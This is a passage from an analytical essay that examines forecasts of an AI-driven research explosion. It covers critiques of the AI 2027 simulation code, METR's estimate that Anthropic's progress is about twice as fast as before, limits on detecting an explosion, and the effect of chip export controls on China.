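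Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the substitution formula with ρ = −0.65, if workers can move between tasks, each halving of the share of tasks that only people can do multiplies the limit on labor by 5.8. To keep raising that limit, AI has to reduce the remaining share from 10 percent to 5, then to 2.5, and so on, and the last tasks may well be the hardest. Whether AI can keep doing this is an empirical question about automation, much like Tadepalli's second condition.

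The simulation starts after AI has fully automated software research, so a government can't use the six-year figure to predict when an explosion will begin. At most, the figure suggests how long the government would have to respond after that point.

### A date that was also an input

A good fit can mean little when a model has many parameters and is fitted to a short record. One example is the 2026 preprint *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*. In its model, AI becomes fully effective at research only after the stock of AI capital passes a threshold, which takes about 46 years. The preprint sets its four AI parameters using data from 2024 and 2025, and reports an excellent fit to six targets.

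However, two of the six are starting values that set the model's units, and two others are forecasts. One forecast is that the economy will cross the threshold after 45 to 47 years. The preprint says in one place that nobody targeted this date directly, and in another that the date directly determines the size of the threshold. If the second statement is right, the model predicts 46 years only because the threshold was set to produce that date.

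The preprint also reports an out-of-sample test, in which the model starts in 2020 and predicts productivity growth of 1.0 percent in 2024, close to a benchmark of 1.1 percent. But the calibration requires growth of 4.6 percent at the start of the AI era, which the preprint places in 2024–2025. The two figures are consistent only if productivity growth more than quadrupled within a year.

For 2050, the preprint predicts productivity growth between 3.5 and 5.4 percent a year, with 95 percent confidence. To get this interval, it assumes that each target could be wrong by about 10 percent, calculates how much the parameters would change, and runs the model with 500 random sets of parameters. Nobody measured the 10 percent, and assuming 20 percent instead would have made the interval roughly twice as wide with the same data and equations.

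## What did outside checks find in the AI 2027 forecasting model?

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. The scenario's timeline was faster than its authors' median forecasts, but they considered it plausible and supported it with a simulation. They also published the simulation's code, so outsiders could check how it worked as well as its predictions.

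### From task lengths to a date

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predict when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". With 5 percent of its compute, the company could run 30 of these AI agents for each of its research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends METR's measurements of AI's "time horizon". An 80 percent time horizon of one hour means that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The best public model in March 2025 had a horizon of 15 minutes, and they estimated that this was doubling every 4.5 months. They also had to judge what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work, and Lifland chose ten years.

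They also had to choose the shape of the curve, and each gave a 40 to 45 percent chance to a "superexponential" curve, in which every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The table shows how many months each combination takes, leaving out the method's smaller adjustments.

| Required time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
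| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's stricter requirement for a superhuman coder adds more than two years to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months if the curve is superexponential. Choosing the superexponential curve therefore makes the disagreement over this requirement matter much less.

The AI 2027 forecasters prefer a method that starts from the point when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a computer can score. It then adds the time needed to close a series of gaps between those tasks and real work. Lifland's median guesses include 3 months for handling large codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. Excluding growth in time horizon, the gaps add up to about two years at the 2024 pace of progress.

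Both methods then shorten the wait because AI speeds up research along the way. Like Davidson's simulation, they draw their inputs at random. With the preferred method, the median was 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for a group of professional forecasters at FutureSearch. When they allowed for events outside the model, their medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033. FutureSearch explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that governments might intervene, and that companies might have setbacks or put other goals first.

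### A physicist reads the code

In June 2025, a pseudonymous computational physicist published a long critique of the model. Lifland checked a draft of the critique for factual errors, and the project later paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo still said that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

The critic mainly objected to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the infinite series of doublings takes 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 whatever its starting value. If AI had started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the model's starting value, it would reach Jurkovic's requirement only about 15 months later than in the table. When another reader made this change in the code, the simulation's median moved to 2035, but its most common arrival date was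 still in 2026.

A curve can be useful even if it breaks down later, as the critic acknowledged, but there should be a good reason to choose it. One reason Lifland and Jurkovic gave was that time horizons had recently grown faster, though they had few data points. They also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks might take less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. The critic replied that shorter release delays would make progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove that argument. In an update he had prepared before the critique appeared, he had also stopped treating the 10 percent as certain.

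The forecasters kept the faster-than-exponential curve. They still argue that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the measured horizon should eventually become infinite. But that argument doesn't establish when the curve starts to steepen or whether each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. Ord's work on the research equation also showed that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. In METR's data, for example, the critic found two faster-than-exponential curves, with three parameters each, that fit the 11 points about equally well. By 2030, one gives a horizon of a few months and the other an infinite one.

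Running the model backward revealed another problem. The model multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by a factor for AI's help, which starts at about 1.1 and rises until the superhuman coder arrives. For 2022, the code gave a factor of about 0.6, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic estimated that the tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster.

In December 2025 the authors added a note about a bug in this part of the code. They had meant only the extra speed, the part of the factor above 1, to grow exponentially, so that a factor rising from 1.1 to 8.5 would be 1.87 at the halfway point. The code applied exponential growth to the whole factor and got 3.06. This mistake made the median date for the superhuman coder about nine months too early. It also explains the strange result for 2022, because the intended formula never falls below 1, however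 far back it runs.

The write-up could also mislead readers about how the model worked. It described a curve, fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would reach the required score of 1.5 in 2026. The simulation instead used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said that the curve had informed his range, and agreed to make the difference clearer. The critic withdrew the charge that the write-up had left out the ranges, since they were in one of its tables.

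The curve also leveled off at an assumed score of about 2.0. Lifland and Jurkovic had reported that changing this limit made little difference, but they had tried only limits above 1.5. With a limit of 1.4, the curve would never have reached the required score. They later added the words "within this range" to their claim.

The critic also found that a widely shared graph of AI 2027's predicted time horizons didn't come from the model. In April 2025, *AI Futures*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, had reported that new OpenAI models landed on "the faster curve we predicted". Lifland said the graph was meant only to give a rough sense of the model. He plotted simulation runs that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the scenario, and agreed that the graph did not represent them. The new models therefore didn't test the simulation, though they may well have supported a faster trend.

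Nobody could check the gaps in the same way, because they concern systems that don't exist yet. A commenter in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that forecasters tend to discover new gaps once AI closes the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from real work, though it conceded that people had once thought chess would require general intelligence. The allowance of 5.5 months for everything overlooked is a guess about how often new gaps will appear.

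### The model that replaced it

In December 2025 the project published a new simulation, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It forecasts three stages. AI first becomes an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff. It then becomes a "superhuman AI researcher", which can replace the human researchers too, and finally it may become superintelligent. The model measures progress in effective compute, and its equation for research effort is, in outline:

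Research effort = experiments completed × value of each experiment

As in Jones's equation, each further improvement in software takes more of this effort. The number of experiments depends on coding labor and compute, and a shortage of compute limits how much extra coding labor can help. The value of each experiment depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

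To predict when the automated coder will arrive, the modelers first estimate how METR's time horizon rises with effective compute when only people do the research. They extend this trend to the horizon they think an automated coder needs, which gives the effective compute required. They then assume that AI's share of coding tasks rises to 100 percent at that level of effective compute.

In the AI 2027 model, progress can accelerate through better research judgment, or "research taste," alone, whereas the explosion in Davidson and Houlden's model depends on getting more work from the same chips. Suppose that each tenfold gain in effective compute makes the next one take twice as much research effort. If the gain also makes each experiment 2.5 times as valuable, the next gain takes 80 percent as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If experiments become only 1.6 times as valuable, the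 next gain takes 125 percent as long, and progress slows. This partly answers the complaint that takeoff models count workers and ignore their ability, but research taste is much harder to measure than the cost of running a model.

The authors ran a basic sensitivity analysis and gave the five most influential parameters their own sliders on the model's website. Users can also switch some features off, which tests part of the model's structure as well as its parameter values. A disagreement between the authors shows how much one input can matter. Lifland thought an automated coder might need a time horizon of 130 years, while Kokotajlo's figure was three years. If the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months, that difference changes the automated coder's arrival date by about two years.

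Some critics of the AI 2027 takeoff forecast complained that its most important assumptions, such as the possibility of a software explosion, determined the result and should have been stated at the start of the write-up. Lifland replied that the model didn't assume an explosion. A substantial share of its runs had none, and in the slowest tenth, superintelligence arrived after 2100. The equations do allow either result, but the share of runs with an explosion depends on ranges the forecasters chose, so that share reflects their beliefs.

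They don't fully accept the new model's results either. With Lifland's inputs, AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence within three years in 43 percent of runs. He adjusted the figure up to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy.

### New data or new judgment?

The project has revised its forecasts several times, and the milestone isn't always the same.

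| Published | Forecast | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in 2028 (Lifland's median) | – |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder in 2030 (Lifland's median) | Revised model, after feedback |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder in 2032 | New treatment of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, previously late 2029) | Faster progress and a lower requirement |
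| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than before | New ways to date the automated coder |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the delay in December 2025 came more from changes to the modeling than from new evidence of slow progress in AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that some newspapers had misreported the revision. To reduce the confusion, the website began to show Kokotajlo's parameters by default instead of Lifland's. A visitor could therefore see a different forecast even though neither man had changed his mind.

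AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. He had cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every 4.5 months, that cut alone accounts for about seven months, or more than a third of the shift. New evidence may have influenced his judgment, but no measurement shows that one year is the right requirement.

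By August the authors were criticizing this part of the model themselves. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that using time horizons has "huge weaknesses". They don't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree sharply about the shape of the curve. The physicist had raised the objection about the curve's shape more than a year earlier.

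They added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work 2 times as fast after six months, 3 times after a year and 5 times after eighteen months. This speed-up is closer to the input the model needs, but somebody still has to judge how large it must be before the engineers are no longer needed. Each author gives the three methods different weights.

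The August version also takes into account that a company has to train a new model before some software improvements can help with research. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, as Ord's argument about the time around the loop suggests.

### The surprise of November 2026

In November METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's help. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

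They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that by the end of that year AI will be able to do all white-collar work. This time new data caused most of the change, but the data also counted against the model. Suppose a reader had given the model an 80 percent chance of being roughly right, and thought that a rival model would have given the observed speed-up a 30 percent chance. By Bayes's rule, the reader's confidence in the model should fall to

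(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.35

In one method, Lifland and colleagues then kept the model and discarded all the runs that didn't match the estimate. The remaining runs have a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. This is a reasonable way to update the inputs if the equations are right. But even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than one run in 25 matches the estimate, and those runs may match only because several inputs happened to be extreme at once. If something missing from the equations caused the speed-up, the matching runs reproduce it for the wrong reason, and their later dates may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

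They also tried simpler methods, most of which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. That gives some protection against errors in the simulation, but several of these methods rely on information from Anthropic, such as its staff's reports of how much AI helps them, so those methods could all be wrong for the same reason. METR's estimate was loose enough that METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and a speed-up at the low end would have left the model much less to explain.

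Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research isn't evidence about the next step, from automating AI research to matching top experts in every field. METR didn't study that step, and the model treats it as more of the same kind of progress. Skeptics think a lack of data from other fields will slow it. Tadepalli also suspects that extra compute for experiments explains more of the speed-up at Anthropic than METR's account suggests. The AI commentator Zvi agrees with the direction of the update, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent.

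### Scoring the scenario

*AI 2027* made dated predictions, so people could compare them with events. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an independent review after six months, found that an AI agent had beaten the score predicted for August on a test of computer use, but not until October. AI Futures Project graded the predictions for all of 2025 and found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The estimate later rose to about 75 percent, and in August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

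If the whole scenario ran at 65 percent of its predicted pace, the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2028 instead of March 2027. But that early 65 percent figure averages measures that differ greatly in how much they matter to a takeoff. Benchmark scores and data center construction raised the average considerably, while AI's boost to research was only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted.

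That boost is what should cause an explosion, and by November 2026 Lifland and colleagues thought it was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may really have become much more useful within a year, but the two assessments also rely on different evidence, which may explain part of the jump.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecast time horizons with AI companies' records of their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, AI could do tasks that took people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the figure is adjusted for unclear tasks and faulty tools. By this standard, the original AI 2027 forecast was more than 100 times too high. As Naam acknowledges, AI 2027 had used METR's test tasks and warned that real work could be different.

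At one doubling every 4.5 months, a hundredfold difference equals about two and a half years of progress. That is close to the two years that Lifland's gaps included for differences between tests and real work. But Naam finds that the difference grew between June and October 2026. If it keeps growing, adding a fixed number of months for each gap won't be enough.

### What public code and dated predictions can prove

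Publishing the code let someone outside the project find errors that readers of the write-up could not have seen. It also lets other researchers build on the work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher had published a simplified version of the newer model, which makes it easier to find out which parts of the full model produce its results.

But publishing code helps catch errors only to the extent that people check it. The project's note about the speed-up bug appeared eight months after the code did, even though the program was short and very well known. Checking the code also could not have shown whether ten years was the right time horizon for a superhuman coder.

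By November 2026 the forecast depended heavily on evidence that outsiders could not see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted the most important data in METR's report. Almost nobody can check the speed-up of 1.7, though anyone can rerun the model with it.

Dated predictions are more useful because they can be proved wrong. The 4 percent forecast shows that the August model was missing something or had poor inputs. A general warning about rapid progress could have hidden this. Accurate predictions also justify some trust, but mainly on similar questions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was mostly right about technology and mostly wrong about politics and culture.

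The forecast for 2027 also depends on politics, because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The forecasters are calling for such a slowdown. If it happens and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, readers won't be able to tell from the missed date whether the model was wrong.

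## Which observations would separate an explosion from fast ordinary progress?

Watching the shape of the growth curve would test a model faster than waiting for its forecast date, but explosive and exponential growth look much alike at first. In their examples, Li and colleagues assume that software initially doubles every 4.5 months and that the exponent in the research equation is 1.39.

| Months | Explosive growth | Exponential with the same starting pace | Exponential fitted to months 0 and 6 |
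|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 26 | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 380 | 10 | 18 |

Someone who knew the exact starting pace might notice the difference by month 6. Without that knowledge, they could fit an exponential curve that doubles every 3.6 months, and it would be off by less than 7 percent throughout the first six months, which is far smaller than the error in estimates of algorithmic efficiency. By month 12 the fitted curve is too low by a factor of 2.7, but by then the singularity is less than five months away.

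### The limits of detection

Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer could tell an explosion from ordinary progress. In their model, improvements arrive at random times. The average wait between them stays the same under ordinary progress, while in an explosion each improvement shortens the average wait for the next by a fixed percentage. The observer decides once, after a set number of improvements, and must have at most a 5 percent chance of error whether progress is ordinary or explosive.

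| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress comes in many small steps, an observer can tell an explosion from fast ordinary progress when software is only about 3.6 times as good as at the start, but if each step is a doubling, the observer can't tell until software is 512 times as good.

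Later waiting times are more informative because the speed-up has had longer to build. The evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements and the square of the speed-up from each one. If each speed-up is an eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many improvements for the same evidence, since 4³ × (1/8)² = 1. Those improvements add up to half as much progress, since 4 × 1/8 = 1/2.

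The assumptions make detection easier: the observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the old pace exactly, knows how large any speed-up would be, and starts watching just as the acceleration would begin. Li and colleagues expect that an observer who didn't know the old pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved it. If the speed-up could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number would be enough. They also note that nobody has measured how large a typical improvement is, so we don't know which row of the table applies.

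Even an observer who knew an explosion was under way couldn't predict its date precisely, because the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. In the version with doublings, a government that needs twelve months to respond and wants a 95 percent chance of being ready has to start while the expected wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. In the example above, that wait is 4.5 months at the start, so even a government that responded immediately would have less than a 95 percent chance of being ready.

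Years of steady growth also don't rule out a later explosion. Li and colleagues try an illustrative range of values for the returns ratio. In the cases where the ratio is above 1, the median time to the singularity is 17 months, but 15 percent of those cases take more than five years.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These limits apply to an observer who sees only when improvements arrive. Someone inside a company can also investigate what causes the improvements. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models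 About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In passages Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in its current one.

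METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI contributes about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

### How solid is the factor of 1.9?

The factor is a ratio, so a slow earlier period can make it high. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards. If a more typical pace for the earlier period was 13 points a year, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

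Other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. Catching up is real progress, but it stops adding to acceleration once a company has caught up.

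The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. A technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got a higher number because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

METR warns that the index may also exaggerate the real improvement, because its tasks have answers that are easy to check and companies can train directly on tasks like these. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding matters more to the feedback loop.

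Epoch AI found earlier that whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the choice of test. Three of its four measures accelerated around the time companies began training models to reason at length. The fourth, based on unusual machine learning problems, rose in a straight line throughout. In those problems, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions.

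### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not other possible causes, such as more staff, more compute for experiments, and new training methods. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites Imas and Garicano's finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves AI's contribution uncertain.

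In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because a more productive employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same extent.

The first problem is that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. In a 2025 METR trial described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but tasks had taken them 19 percent longer with it. The tools are now much better, so the trial is no guide to today's productivity.

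Davidson and Houlden's median inputs give a rough idea of the second problem. With those inputs, the speed of progress rises with researchers' productivity to the power of 0.3. A twelvefold gain in productivity would make progress 2.1 times as fast, while a threefold gain would make it only 1.4 times as fast. Making progress 1.7 times as fast requires a sixfold gain. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate if employees overstated their gains twofold, but not if they overstated them fourfold.

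Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses the amount of code merged, rather than polls, to estimate how much coding agents raise researchers' output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him. By the formula above, doubling output would speed up progress by only 23 percent, so his result alone can't account for the factor of 1.7 either.

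METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations are unsure how to combine it. For outside readers, the 80 percent figure is therefore a well-informed opinion that they can't fully check.

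That opinion carries more weight because METR's team, according to Zvi, hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration.

### What Anthropic had reported

Anthropic's published estimates had been lower and less clear. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusions about AI research. Among other problems, the report relied on a weak staff survey and overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

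Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was compatible with 1.97 but also with 1.3, so readers couldn't tell how close the company was to its own threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

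In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a short instruction, under human oversight. The index doesn't measure how fast research advances, and the share could rise to 26 percent with little effect on that pace if Claude took over tasks that had never delayed anyone.

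Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that many of the conclusions in METR's report match his own. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Both organizations work from the same internal data, so their agreement adds little to what either found alone.

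### Sixteen minutes of work

Naam's workplace data seem to point the other way. They show 80 percent time horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He compares these figures with the original AI 2027 forecast and with estimates based on current test scores. Among the models METR has tested, the time horizon doubles with about every five-point increase on Epoch's index. Horizons estimated from this relationship are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

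Some of this gap was expected. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field might need only a tenth of that time. Dividing the gaps by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or eight to nine months of progress at one doubling every 4.5 months.

The 80 percent standard also makes the result very sensitive to bad tasks. Suppose AI's success rate falls by 2 percentage points each time tasks get twice as long. If 6 percent of attempts fail because the instructions were unclear or a tool broke, those failures cut the measured time horizon to an eighth of what it would otherwise be. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for such failures and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But a small error in the adjustment could remove most of the threefold gap.

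Naam's figures are compatible with METR's. Naam's come from different companies and measure how long AI can work without help, whereas METR heard that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. An assistant that reliably does 16-minute jobs can save a researcher hours a day.

His comparison most weakens forecasts that use benchmark time horizons to predict when coding will be automated. It supports models like Tadepalli's, in which tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest, but it doesn't show how long AI will remain unable to do them.

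METR's findings favor models in which AI speeds up research well before it can do research alone over models in which little changes until full automation. But they don't settle whether an explosion will happen, because a feedback loop too weak to cause one can also double the pace of progress. Suppose each 1 percent improvement in AI leads to a further 0.42 percent through faster research. That 0.42 percent leads to another 0.18 percent, and so on, for a total of 1.7 percent. If staff and compute keep growing as before, progress settles at 1.7 times its old pace. An explosion would require a loop more than twice as strong.

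### Three predictions for the next year

METR's figure of 1.9 is the average pace for the year since October 2025, measured against an average of 1 before then. Because it is an average, it doesn't show whether the pace was rising or falling by the end of that year. The table gives three hypothetical histories with the same average and assumes that each continues in the same way.

| | Pace over the past year | Average for the past year | Average for the next year |
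|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 1.9 throughout | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Continuing acceleration | Rises steadily from 1 to 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Fading boost | Falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.3, then to 1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Another year of scores could separate cases as different as these, but it might not separate milder ones. If the pace rose from 1.6 to 2.2 over the past year and reaches 2.8 by the end of the coming year, it will average 2.5 for the coming year. METR's interval for the past year already extends to 2.8, so with similar uncertainty around an estimate of 2.5, it would be hard to tell continued acceleration from a one-time jump.

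Dividing next year's progress by the past year's would at least avoid the dispute about whether 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The ratio would be 1 after a one-time jump, about 1.9 in the table's version of continuing acceleration, and about 0.5 if the boost faded.

The causes of each pattern predict other evidence too:

- **One-time jump:** AI gets better at research tasks it already does, but these no longer limit progress. Researchers who get a newer model work only slightly faster than colleagues with the old one.
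- **Continuing acceleration:** AI keeps taking over tasks that had limited progress. The tasks it completes alone in Naam's workplace data get much longer, and new models speed up research more than their predecessors did.
- **Fading boost:** Anthropic has finished catching up, or a new training method has delivered most of its gains. Anthropic's pace falls back toward that of other leading companies, and each further improvement takes more research.

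Data from other companies would be especially useful. If AI is the main cause, OpenAI and Google should speed up as their models reach a similar level, but if Anthropic was mostly catching up, there is no reason to expect them to. The first piece of evidence in the list would also be easy to collect, because a company could give its newest model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before everyone else.

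A year of clear acceleration wouldn't prove that a singularity was coming, because Ord's version with a minimum time around the loop also speeds up before it settles at a constant rate. A slower year would be ambiguous too, because companies might have slowed down deliberately, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to do. The pace could then fall even while the feedback got stronger. To tell a deliberate slowdown from a fading boost, an observer would need to know how much compute and staff time the companies had withheld.

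METR may be able to tell an explosion from fast ordinary progress. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and much the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval from Anthropic, which can still redact some material, including customer data and certain details of how its models work.

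## What can models say about withholding compute from rivals and dangerous actors?

A government that withholds chips from a rival wants to know how much later the rival's AI will reach a given level, and what the extra time is good for. To forecast that, an analyst has to estimate four things:

- how much compute the control denies the rival
- how much of it the rival gets anyway, by smuggling, renting or making its own chips
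- how far the remaining shortage slows the rival's AI
- how much the delay is worth

The best-documented case is the American control on AI chips for China, which began in October 2022.

### From missing chips to months of delay

By the end of 2025, China had bought legally or produced chips with the combined computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of another 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

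Nobody knows how many chips China would have had without the controls. The table assumes 5 million, an invented number. It also assumes that effective compute grows 12-fold a year, in line with the estimate given earlier, and that the shortage doesn't affect China's algorithms.

| Smuggled through 2025 | China's total (H100-equivalents) | Delay caused by the controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 6.9 months |
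| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 5.8 months |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 4.8 months |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 2.8 months |

The uncertainty about smuggling changes the delay by three months. The invented figure for how many chips China would otherwise have had matters even more. With 660,000 smuggled chips, the delay is about two months if that figure is 3 million and eight months if it is 10 million. The delay also depends on how fast effective compute grows, because a rival takes longer to make up for missing chips when growth is slower. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, the 4.8-month delay becomes 8.6 months.

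It is now harder to tell how much computing power the American control denies China, because China's government wants companies to use domestic processors and is keeping chips out as well. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that American officials licensed these chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but that they are recorded as "Approved, not shipped." Around 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. Any shortage that Beijing would have caused anyway is not an effect of the American control.

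### How many chips get through?

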